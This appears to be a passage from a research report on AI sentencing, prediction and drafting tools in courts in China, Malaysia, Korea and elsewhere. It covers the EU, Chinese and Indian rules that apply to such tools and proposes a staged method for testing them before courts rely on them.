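The evidence on legal professionals is about how much they trust advice, not whether they notice errors in it. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms*, surveyed 1,019 people with experience in law or policing, of whom 2.8% had been judges. Participants read about a first offender who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to transport cocaine. Sentencing guidelines suggested 5 to 15 years, but an adviser recommended two years. Participants' sentences were about equally close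 to the recommendation whether it came from an algorithm or an experienced judge, and closer when it came from a prosecutor or probation officer. Every participant received advice, so the experiment doesn't show how much the algorithm's recommendation changed their sentences.

In another part of the survey, participants forecast whether defendants would reoffend, saw some advice and could then revise their forecasts. Kennedy and colleagues measured the influence of the advice as follows:

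weight of advice = |final forecast − first forecast| / |advice − first forecast|

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. The weight was below 0.5 in 79% of responses, but algorithms had slightly more influence than judges. People's comments about algorithms did not reliably reflect how they used them. One participant wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" after changing a forecast to match the algorithm's exactly.

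In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025), about 3,500 Japanese participants acted as jurors in murder cases, including one in which a woman had killed her abusive husband. They received conflicting advice from a judge and an AI system, one recommending prison and the other a suspended sentence. The participants gave the judge's view no more weight than the AI's, even when there were mitigating circumstances.

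Real judges have received advice from risk tools, with mixed results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised trial in a court, with a sample of 1,891. Judges who saw the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but made about as many errors about reoffending as judges who did not. In many of the cases where judges followed the tool, they might have made the same decision without it.

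Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports on a study of more than 50,000 convictions for drug offences, fraud and larceny in Virginia. AI recommendations of alternatives such as probation seem to have reduced jail time for low-risk offenders, but judges still appeared to discriminate against Black offenders. Judges who can depart from a recommendation can correct the system's mistakes, but they can also act on their own biases.

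Judges may respond differently to a program that proposes a verdict or sentence than to a risk-assessment tool. No experiment seems to have tested whether practising judges catch a criminal-judgment prediction system's errors when shown its output.

### How influence can make a system look more accurate

If judges move their sentences towards a system's predictions, the system's accuracy rises even if its predictions are no better. Suppose three judges have similar theft cases and would give sentences of 10, 12 and 20 months. The system predicts 12 months for each case, and every judge moves halfway towards that prediction, a weight of 0.5 on Kennedy and colleagues' scale. The table shows the results for this prediction and for a prediction of 18 months.

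| | Without the system | System predicts 12 | System predicts 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 10 months | 11 months | 14 months |
| Judge B | 12 months | 12 months | 15 months |
| Judge C | 20 months | 16 months | 19 months |
| Average sentence | 14 months | 13 months | 16 months |

A prediction of 12 months differs from the sentences the judges would have given alone by 2, 0 and 8 months, an average of 3.3. It differs from the sentences they actually gave by 1, 0 and 4 months, an average of 1.7, so the error is halved even though the system hasn't changed.

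The harsher system improves just as much. Its average error falls from 5.3 months to 2.7, although it has raised the average sentence by two months. In general, if every judge gives the advice a weight of w:

new error = (1 − w) × old error

At a weight of 1, all judges follow the system and its error is zero. Bex and Prakken describe this extreme case and warn that people would then tend to treat the predicted decision as the legally correct one, whether or not anyone could justify it.

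The gap between the shortest and longest sentences also shrinks from ten months to five with either system. Whether this makes treatment more equal depends on why Judge C would have given 20 months. If Judge C is simply harsh, 16 months may be fairer. But if the thief had injured someone and the system's input did not mention it, the system has shortened a justified sentence. The accuracy score rises by the same amount in both situations.

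Retraining can make the effect permanent. With the harsher system, the median sentence rises from 12 months to 15. A new version trained on these judgments would learn to predict about 15 months for this kind of theft, although the judges would have given less without the earlier version. To measure the system's real error, researchers would need sentences that judges wrote down before seeing its prediction.

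## Use in courts and the rules that apply

Courts already use AI, mostly for work other than predicting outcomes. *IT enhances accuracy, convenience in Chinese courts* (China Daily, 2025) reports that a court in Urumqi, in western China, is piloting software that translates and transcribes what litigants say. The Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) describes Indian courts translating judgments with AI, and the High Court of Kerala has made an AI tool compulsory for recording witness statements. Anyone can check a transcript against what the witness said, so these tools avoid most of the problems of predicting verdicts.

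Fewer tools predict outcomes in criminal cases, and nearly all of these recommend or check sentences. No court seems to use one to decide guilt, and none seems to have published its tool's score on CAIL2018 or a similar benchmark.

### Drafting in Shenzhen

The best-documented system in court use drafts text and does not predict outcomes. The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court started the project in 2023, assigned 11 judges to it full time and launched the system on 28 June 2024. By June 2026 the system had assisted in more than 600,000 cases, according to Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), based on an interview with the legal scholar Liu Zhuang. The Supreme People's Court has added the system to its national case-handling platform, and 23 courts are trying it before a full rollout. The system began with civil and commercial disputes and now also covers criminal and administrative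 cases.

The system takes in the parties' written submissions and evidence. It produces a summary of the facts, a list of the disputed points, questions for the judge to ask at the hearing, and a draft of the judgment's reasoning. In *How do judges use large language models*, Liu and Li (2025) describe a process in which the judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises them. In a fraud case, for example, the judge might decide on a conviction and two years in prison, and the model would then draft the reasons.

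The judge gives the model the outcome, so a score for predicting outcomes would be meaningless. A useful test would check whether the summaries leave out important facts and whether the drafted reasons are sound. Liu told Yicai that the risk of invented content is very low because the system looks up statutes in a legal database as it writes, and that many judges who use it agree. This is users' experience, not a measured error rate. Looking up statutes also doesn't prevent the model from omitting a witness statement from its summary.

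Liu also raises a concern called the "echo of bias". Judges who write out the reasons for a decision sometimes notice that those reasons are weak. A model that supplies well-organised arguments for whatever the judge first decided could remove that check. Liu presents this as a hypothesis that does not yet have enough evidence. It is plausible because Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that language models can argue either side of the same appeal convincingly.

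The published results measure how many cases judges handle, not the quality of their judgments. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports that the city's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before, a rise of 50%. A comparison of two years cannot separate the system's effect from changes in staffing or in the mix of cases. Comparing how often higher courts changed AI-assisted judgments and other judgments would give a rough measure of quality, but those figures do not seem to be public.

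The total of 600,000 cases is also hard to interpret. The system covered 85 steps at its launch, from filing a case to producing documents, according to Shenzhen Government Online, so a case might count even if the system only helped to file it. The number of criminal judgments with AI-drafted reasoning is unknown.

### Sentencing tools in Chinese courts

Other Chinese tools do predict sentences. A district court in Shandong province introduced sentencing software in 2006, and the Blavatnik School of Government's *China* (2025), a survey of AI in Chinese criminal justice, describes several later systems.

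| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 206 System (Shanghai) | Documents from the criminal case file | Checks for missing evidence, applicable laws and a recommended sentence |
| Xiao Baogong | Information about the case, compared with earlier judgments | A suggested penalty for prosecutors or judges |
| Little Judge Bao (first used by prosecutors in Guangdong) | The case, compared with precedents and official interpretations of the law | A predicted sentence |
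| Software in Shanghai, Hainan and Guangzhou | Factors the judge selects, such as the blood alcohol level in a drink-driving case | The average sentence in similar past cases |
| Jiangsu High People's Court's warning platform | The case file and the actual sentence | A warning if the sentence is too far from the predicted one |

Judges still decide the sentence and may disregard the recommendations. The average sentence from similar cases is easier to question than a prediction alone, but it doesn't show how much the sentences varied. An average of three months could come from courts that all gave three months, or from courts that gave one month in half of the cases and five months in the other half.

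The Jiangsu platform calculates a "deviance ratio" from the predicted and actual sentences and issues a warning when the ratio passes a fixed threshold. Suppose the ratio is the difference divided by the predicted term, and the threshold is 30%. If courts usually give 12 months for a certain theft and the program wrongly predicts 8, an ordinary 12-month sentence deviates by 50% and triggers a warning. If the program wrongly predicts 18 months and the judge gives 20, the deviation is 11%, so the platform issues no warning even though the sentence is eight months above the usual one.

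The value of the warnings therefore depends on how accurately the program predicts prison terms, and errors in such predictions were large in the published benchmarks. The Jiangsu court does not seem to have published its program's error rate or the share of warnings that led a judge to correct a mistake. It may have measured both internally, so the lack of published figures is not evidence that the platform works badly.

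Officials have mostly published praise for such tools or figures on their speed. In a 2019 report on the 206 System, a Shanghai police officer said that the software made it impossible for police to create false evidence or leave evidence out. Nobody seems to have published a test of that claim. A drafting system in Hainan reportedly cut the time needed to produce a judgment by more than half, but this does not show whether the judgments were better or worse.

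### Malaysia's sentencing trials

More is known about individual recommendations in Malaysia, because some courts have stated them in their judgments. Courts in the state of Sabah began using an AI sentencing tool in February 2020. According to The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020), the tool was meant to make sentences more equal and covered two offences, drug possession and rape, in Sabah and neighbouring Sarawak. In July 2021 the judiciary announced that it would extend the tool in phases to lower courts in Peninsular Malaysia.

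The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* (2026) explains how the extended version works. The judge enters the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record and, in drug cases, the quantity of the drug. The program then recommends a range of sentences based on comparable cases. The judge makes the decision, and the Malaysian government has described the tool as a "non-binding guideline".

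The comparable cases all come from courts in Sabah and Sarawak, so a judge in Kuala Lumpur receives a recommendation based on sentencing practice in another part of the country. That practice may differ from local practice, just as sentencing differs between Chinese regions. The inputs also include nationality, occupation and marital status, which could change the recommendation even when they have no legal bearing on the offence. A swap test would show whether they do, but no results seem to be public.

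The main field evidence comes from the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, which found that judges in Sabah and Sarawak followed the recommendation in a third of the cases it analysed (MalaysiaNow, 2022). Some judges went below the recommendation because of mitigating factors, and others went above it to deter offenders. The institute also thought the training data, which covered only 2014 to 2019, was somewhat limited.

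The one-third figure measures how often judges and the tool agreed, not how accurate the tool was. When they disagreed, the tool was probably wrong if the judge gave a shorter sentence because of a mitigating factor that the form did not ask about, but it may have been closer to normal practice if the judge was unusually harsh. Agreement is also ambiguous, because the judge might have chosen the same sentence without the tool.

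The Blavatnik School lists three reported cases.

| Case | Offence | Recommendation | Sentence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Denis* (2020) | Possessing 0.01 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 12 months | Reduced without explanation |
| *Adrian Kheung Peng Yin* (2021) | Voluntarily causing hurt | Fine of 800–1,000 ringgit | Fine of 1,800 ringgit | None reported |
| *Sukerdi bin Damit* (2025) | Possessing 0.07 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 10 months | Upheld |

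The tool recommended ten months in both drug cases, although the quantity was seven times larger in the second. There may be a good reason, such as a difference in criminal records, but the reported details do not include one. In the 2025 case, the defendant argued on appeal that the recommended sentence was excessive. The High Court upheld it because the magistrate had applied the right sentencing principles and considered the relevant factors. In its stated reasons, the court did not assess the tool's accuracy.

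The tool could also affect convictions. According to the Sarawak Tribune, the early pilot included a plan to tell defendants the likely outcome before they chose their plea. An innocent defendant who expected a short sentence might then plead guilty to avoid a trial, so an error in the predicted sentence could contribute to a wrongful conviction.

The nationwide trial was due to end in April 2022, and it was not yet clear how courts would use the tool afterwards, according to The Star's *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (2022). No evaluation of the trial seems to have been published.

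### Korea's roadmap and the review of its research

South Korea is still at the planning stage. In August 2025 the judiciary's advisory committee on AI recommended gradually introducing AI to support criminal trials and sentencing, provided that the technology's fairness and reliability are verified and judges make the final review (MLex, *AI may be used to support trial sentencing, South Korea panel advises*, 2025). In December 2025 the Supreme Court adopted a staged Judicial AI Roadmap, whose tasks include improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending.

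"Improving the sentencing system" could mean predicting a prison term, finding similar cases or calculating a range from the sentencing guidelines. There seems to be no public description of the tool's inputs and outputs, so researchers can't yet evaluate it.

The Korean courts' current AI tools perform tasks other than predicting judgments. The Korea Times' *AI expected to streamline dockets, reduce backlogs in Korean courts* describes a platform for legal research and trial management. A Korean judge quoted by Thomson Reuters lists functions that extract key information from indictments and identify the governing law. The judiciary is also developing its own language model to assist judges, according to Stanford RegLab's *RegLab Hosts South Korean Supreme Court Justice Sook-Yeon Lee* (2026).

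In *Governing adjudication with AI*, Choi and Oh (2026) reviewed Korean research on legal judgment prediction and found that its legal and technical sides had developed separately. No study had both an engineer and a jurist among its authors, so engineers chose tasks and labels without a jurist as co-author. Legal scholars debated the use of such systems, but none of their work evaluated a Korean model.

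Shared authorship is a crude measure of cooperation, because engineers can consult legal experts without naming them as authors. But choosing what a system should predict is a legal decision, as Choi and Oh argue. They propose dividing prediction in Korean criminal cases into three stages: whether the defendant is guilty, which legal provision applies, and what the sentence should be.

The division helps because the existing Korean datasets test different predictions. The 10,500 cases collected by Hwang and colleagues test the prediction of fines and prison terms, while Jeong and Lee's acquittals test the prediction of guilt, so a good result on one is no evidence about the other. Separate scores would also show how errors accumulate. If, among defendants whom a court convicted, a system gets guilt right for 90%, the provision right for 95% of those, and the sentencing range right for half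 of the defendants with both correct, it gets all three right for only about 43% (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.50).

Choi and Oh want engineers and jurists to design systems together around three constitutional values: judicial independence, the duty to give reasons, and the culpability principle, which ties punishment to the offender's personal blame. Before any system is deployed, they want controlled access to court data and simple, interpretable systems as a baseline. They suggest SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. These could show that a defendant's occupation raised the predicted sentence, but a lawyer would still have to judge whether the law allows that.

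### What the rules require

Rules in the European Union, China and India all leave the decision to a human judge, but they differ in the evidence they require before a court uses a tool.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Evidence of accuracy | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, but the relevant obligations start on 2 December 2027 | Required, with no minimum score | Must be relevant and representative for the intended use |
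| Chinese Supreme People's Court's opinion of 2022 | Guidance for courts | Systems must be open to evaluation | No test data specified |
| Indian draft regulations | Not yet final | Impact assessment required, accuracy test optional | Training data must be accurate and representative; no test data specified |

Annex III of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) lists high-risk uses of AI, including systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. A program that recommends sentences fits this description, and one that drafts legal reasoning probably does too.

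Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must state that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. Article 10 requires training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The data must also reflect the place and setting in which the system will operate. A provider that had tested a sentencing tool in only one region would therefore have to justify selling it to courts in another.

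The Act leaves the choice of metric and threshold largely to the provider, who also carries out the conformity assessment for this category without an outside body. It does not specifically require testing on documents that existed before the judgment, but it does require relevant data, so a court that wants to use the tool while cases are open has good grounds to ask for such documents.

A tool that only flags unusual sentences might be exempt from these duties. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that detect deviations from earlier decision-making patterns, if they pose no significant risk and are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people. A European version of the Jiangsu platform could therefore be difficult to classify.

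None of the high-risk duties applies to court systems yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Systems for public authorities that are already on the market have until 2 August 2030, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, which was written while the amendment was still a proposal. Kennedys also notes that the proposal left the content of Articles 9 to 15 unchanged.

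Under the Chinese opinion, AI may not decide in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. Its results serve only as a reference, and the judge remains accountable. In March 2026, the president of the Supreme People's Court repeated that AI only assists judges, according to Caixin Global's *China’s Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026). The opinion also encourages tools, such as the one in Jiangsu, that warn when a judgment deviates from the norm.

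The opinion requires that the relevant authorities be able to examine and evaluate a system's data and logic, and that users receive an understandable account of its abilities and limits. The provisions quoted by the Blavatnik School of Government set no accuracy threshold and do not specify which cases to test a system on. The school describes the opinion as policy guidance, not an enforceable regulation, and notes that it does not settle whether courts must tell the parties about their use of AI. Without such a duty, a defendant might never learn about a prediction and so be unable to challenge it.

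India's rules would restrict prediction most. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* is a draft dated 3 June 2026. The court later extended the comment period to 15 July, and Jagran still described the rules as a draft on 24 November.

Regulation 16 bars courts from using AI for "dispute-outcome prediction", but Regulation 20 allows AI output on sentencing questions if a human reviews it, treats it as advisory and evaluates it independently. The draft does not define outcome prediction, so it is unclear whether a recommended prison term would count. A program trained on the Hindi bail cases to predict whether a judge will grant bail seems to fall under Regulation 16. Regulation 20 also bans scores that estimate whether a person will reoffend or fail to appear in court.

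The draft requires an impact assessment before a court adopts any AI system, covering the source, quality and representativeness of the training data and the risks of error and bias. Regulation 36 describes a trial in a closed environment that would measure accuracy, reliability and fairness without affecting real cases. But the authority "may" order this trial "in suitable cases", so a system could go into use without one. The draft sets no minimum accuracy and does not specify which cases a trial should use.

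Courts would also have to audit every approved system in-house at least once a year, and could not share source code or datasets with outsiders to do so. Each High Court would publish a yearly summary of the results, but independent researchers could not rerun the tests on the same data.

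## How a system could be tested before a court relies on it

A court could test a prediction system in stages, starting with tests that can't affect any defendant and ending with a trial run in real cases. Researchers have proposed or carried out each stage separately, mostly for tools that don't predict criminal judgments. The table shows one possible order. The court should fix each stopping rule before seeing any results, so that nobody can relax the rule for a system the court already likes.

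| Stage | Question | Data | Comparison | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the use | Who will read the output, and before which decision? | Documents that person has at that moment | How the person decides now | The input doesn't exist yet, or the output could not change any decision |
| Predict pending cases | Can the system forecast future judgments? | Open cases, with predictions stored in advance | A simple rule, such as the usual term for the charge | The system doesn't beat the simple rule |
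| Run unseen | Does it work on every file the court receives? | All eligible cases over several months | Judges who never see the output | Errors pass a set limit for any type of case or defendant |
| Review blind | Who was right when system and judge differed? | Disagreements and a sample of agreements | Both answers, without their source | Experts reject the system's answers more often than the judges' |
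| Controlled trial | Do judges decide better with the system? | Judges or cases assigned by lot | Decisions with and without the output | Harm passes a set limit, or no benefit appears by the planned end |

### The user and the moment of use

Medvedeva and McBride end their review with a checklist for developers of judgment-prediction systems. Developers should:

- identify the user
- define the system's purpose and the stage of the case at which the user will need it
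- check that the test data match what the user has at that stage
- decide whether the system must explain its predictions, and how
- identify possible benefits and harms, including the effects of wrong predictions on people's cases and lives
- consider wider effects on legal procedure, the law and society

For a program that recommends prison terms for theft, the user might be a judge who has found the defendant guilty but has not yet considered the sentence. The input would be the judge's findings, saved at that point so that nobody could adjust them to fit the sentence. A forecast for defence lawyers would need a separate test.

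Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, began in this way with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. In the civil cases they studied, companies that buy unpaid debts were asking for judgment against people, most of whom had never responded. Judges and court attorneys helped define seven legal requirements, such as proof that the company owns the debt. The researchers then used the language model GPT-4.1 to build an assistant that reports whether a case meets each requirement and quotes the evidence from the file, but does not predict the judge's decision.

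Law students checked 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Three students read each case, and the majority decided. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum. The court had granted every request in a random sample of 92, although six had one of the most serious defects. A program that always predicted "granted" would have been 100% accurate on that sample, despite being wrong about the law in six cases.

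### Predicting judgments that do not exist yet

In the next stage, researchers collect documents from open cases, store each prediction with its date and the program's version, and wait for the courts to decide. This rules out both memorised judgments and input taken from the court's final account of the facts.

The nearest completed example is JURI SAYS, a website that predicts European Court of Human Rights decisions in real time. According to Medvedeva and McBride, its developers reported 75% accuracy in 2020, using summaries the court publishes before it decides. In a later study with a similar but smaller dataset, the reported accuracy was 65% to 68%, depending on the year of the test cases, so a court should not rely on a single year's result.

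The theft program could be compared with a simple rule that predicts the most common sentence for the charge and the sum stolen. If the program's average error were 2.5 months and the rule's were 2.4, the court could stop testing, having spent little and affected nobody.

### Running unseen beside a working court

In a silent run, the court feeds every eligible case to the program, but nobody involved in a case sees the output. The program must handle poor scans, missing pages and defendants with several charges, which researchers might have left out of the previous test. Since the judges decide unaided, the program can't influence the sentences used to score it.

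Half of the randomised bail trial mentioned earlier, in Dane County, Wisconsin, worked much like a silent run because judges did not see the system's recommendations. The system, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to score the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation on bail. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues compared the recommendations with the judges' decisions in that half of the trial.

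The judge and the tool disagreed in slightly more than 30% of cases, and the tool was usually harsher. Following it automatically would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have committed a new crime if released without paying. The judge's decisions were clearly preferable if one such error is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a new crime. Llama 3, a general language model, also did worse than the judge.

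The county could have learned from this comparison alone that the tool should not replace the judge. But the judge doesn't see the tool's output during a silent run, so the run can't show whether reading it would improve the judge's decisions.

### Reviewing disagreements without knowing the source

If the program predicts 8 months for a theft and the judge gives 14, the judgment alone does not show which term is better. Experts could read the case file and see both terms in random order, then say whether each is lawful and which they would defend on appeal. Both terms need to be presented in the same format, because a judge's writing style could reveal which one came from the judge.

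The experts should also review some cases in which the program and the judge agreed, since both may be wrong. The imaginary program that always answered "granted" in Los Angeles would never have disagreed with the judge, so experts who reviewed only disagreements would have missed the six serious defects.

Each case needs more than one expert reviewer because experts often disagree. In *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), two experienced Pakistani lawyers compared judicial opinions blind and agreed on which was better 73% of the time. Using three reviewers helps but takes more time. In Los Angeles, each review took an average of 14.1 minutes, so three reviews of 188 cases took about 130 hours. A criminal file with witness statements would take much longer.

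### How many acquittals a test needs

A program that outputs guilty or not guilty also needs a test of its false guilty rate. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of no errors on n innocent defendants is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a program makes no errors on n innocent defendants, the upper 95% confidence bound on its false guilty rate is about 3/n, where the 3 approximates −ln(0.05). With 30 such defendants, the rate could still be nearly 10%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 such cases without an error, and more if the program makes any errors.

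| Innocent defendants called guilty | Cases needed for an upper bound of 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 |
| 1 | about 475 |
| 2 | about 630 |
| 5 | about 1,050 |

In practice, researchers have to use acquitted defendants as a proxy for innocent ones. If courts acquit one defendant in 1,000, researchers need about 300,000 randomly drawn cases to find 300 acquittals. A court that tries 10,000 defendants a year would have to continue its silent run for 30 years to reach 300 acquittals. All of China's courts together would need almost nine months at the 2024 rate of 418 acquittals a year in public prosecutions.

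The alternative is to collect acquittals deliberately from many courts and years, and add a separate random sample of convictions. This can still give a false guilty rate, because that rate depends only on the acquitted defendants. However, it does not preserve the real mix of cases, so it cannot directly measure how far to trust a particular output.

A program might be wrong about 1% of acquitted defendants and 1% of convicted ones. In a test on 300 acquittals and 300 convictions, 99% of its "not guilty" answers would be right. Among 100,000 ordinary defendants, 100 of them acquitted, it would answer "not guilty" for 99 acquitted and 999 convicted people, so only 9% of those answers would be right. Researchers can correct for the difference if they know the real acquittal rate.

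Correcting for the way the acquittals were chosen is harder. A keyword search finds those with standard wording, and some may fall under laws that have since changed. Old acquittals also usually come with the court's finished account of the facts, not the file as it stood before the verdict. The 1% bound would then apply only to acquittals like those in the collection. It would be better for many courts to save the file before every verdict, then keep all the acquittals and a random sample of the convictions. The system could then be tested on what was known before each verdict, but the courts would still have to wait for enough acquittals.

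### What a controlled trial adds

A program can predict well and still fail to improve decisions, because judges may ignore it or overrule it in the wrong cases. Comparing courts before and after they adopt a tool gives weak evidence, since other things change too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 22 such observational studies of risk tools. The review found small reductions in imprisonment, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. A trial that assigns the tool at random avoids this problem.

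Researchers can first test a system in a simulation. Worledge and colleagues had 66 law students review debt cases, half of them with the assistant. Students with the assistant assessed 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly and worked about 26% faster. However, only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved one of the most serious defects. Students with the assistant rejected nine of those 11 cases, and students without it rejected eight. The researchers are planning a year-long study in the court.

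Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report the final results from Dane County. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court official and the lawyers on both sides received the risk score in a randomly chosen half of first hearings. The researchers then followed up for two years.

The score changed decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, the share released without having to pay fell from 58% to 45%. But new criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either. Danser and colleagues suggest that the score was poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people, and that bail decisions affected the behaviour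 of only about 5% of those arrested.

A trial of a sentencing program should measure time in custody and disparities between groups, as well as how often judges follow the program. No later outcome shows whether a sentence was right, so the trial would also have to rely on appeals, reversals and blind review. If higher courts changed 5% of sentences, the trial would need about 6,700 cases in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that rate to 4%, at the usual 5% significance threshold. Wrongful convictions are probably too rare for any trial of this size to detect a change, so the false guilty rate needs a separate test beforehand.

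In the largest trial of AI in courts, Mehmood and colleagues randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges, rather than cases, to three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT, an assistant for legal research and drafting, and training on how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the control group received only the general course. In a district with a typical share of judges in the first group, courts resolved an estimated 6.3% more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly.

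The trial shows that a national court system can assign a tool at random, although the assistant it tested does not predict verdicts. It also shows that a court has to test the training along with the tool, since judges used the assistant about four times as much after specific training. The evidence on the quality of decisions is weaker, because appeal figures were available only for whole districts and a decision can be appealed without being wrong.

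Randomising judges rather than cases prevents a judge from learning the program's patterns in some cases and applying them to the rest. It also requires many judges, because decisions by the same judge tend to be alike.

The Dane County trial also shows why a court needs a rule for when to act on results. An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found hints that the score might spare women unnecessarily harsh decisions while making decisions stricter for men it rated as risky. Ben-Michael and colleagues later found no significant change in the judge's error rates for either sex. The county had already announced, in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), that it would provide the score for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the final summary.

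### Who could pay for the tests

In *There is no free benchmark* (PNAS, July 2026), Guha, Zhang and colleagues argue for public testing of legal AI and consider who could provide it. Companies that sell the tools have the money and engineers, but also an interest in choosing easy tests. Law firms know how lawyers use the tools, but gain an advantage over competitors by keeping their results private. Academics are more independent, but often lack funding, real case files and access to commercial products. Public bodies have a mandate to test what matters to everyone, but usually lack technical staff.

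Guha and colleagues also explain why testing is expensive. Lawyers have to grade much of the output by hand, often with several graders per answer, and each additional system adds to the cost. Laws differ between places and change over time, so researchers might have to repeat a test on evictions for every county, every year. Once researchers publish the test cases, developers may train on them, so the next test needs new cases.

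The proposals for testing depend on the budget. A well-funded independent body could run regular tests, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has done for face recognition since 1994, using data it keeps private. With less money, a public body could coordinate a consortium, and with very little it could fund small studies of the most important uses. A consortium would suit criminal-judgment prediction, because courts hold the pending files and will supply the outcomes, while universities can design the test. Predictions are also cheaper to score than legal writing, at least until the blind review.

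### Objections to testing

The Dane County trial took about six and a half years from the first randomised case to the final summary, and a language model would be long out of date by then. A court could instead repeat the pending-case test and silent run for each new version, and hold a new trial only when a version changes what judges see or how they use it. Repeating the two tests might take months for sentencing predictions, but it would not work for predictions of guilt, because acquittals accumulate too slowly.

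Confidentiality is another obstacle, since criminal files may contain medical records and the names of victims. A court can run the program on its own computers and release only the totals, but outsiders then can't check the results. Giving an independent auditor access under a duty of secrecy would partly solve this.

The most serious objection to a randomized trial is that chance should not affect how long someone spends in prison. But a court that introduces an untested program for everyone also exposes defendants to its errors, and without a comparison group it may never discover them. A randomized trial is defensible only if there is real doubt about whether the program helps and earlier tests have found no serious harm. These conditions would be very hard to meet for a program that predicts for judges whether a defendant is guilty.

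Consent is also difficult. In Pakistan, two ethics boards approved the study and the judges agreed to take part, but the study also affected the people whose cases they decided. The Dane County design assumed that arrested people did not know whether the judge had seen a score, so this knowledge could not change their behaviour. Hiding a recommended sentence would be unfair to a defendant who might want to challenge it. Disclosing it could lead to more appeals in the group with recommendations, even if its sentences were no worse. A blind review of randomly chosen sentences from both groups would therefore be a fairer measure than the appeal rate.
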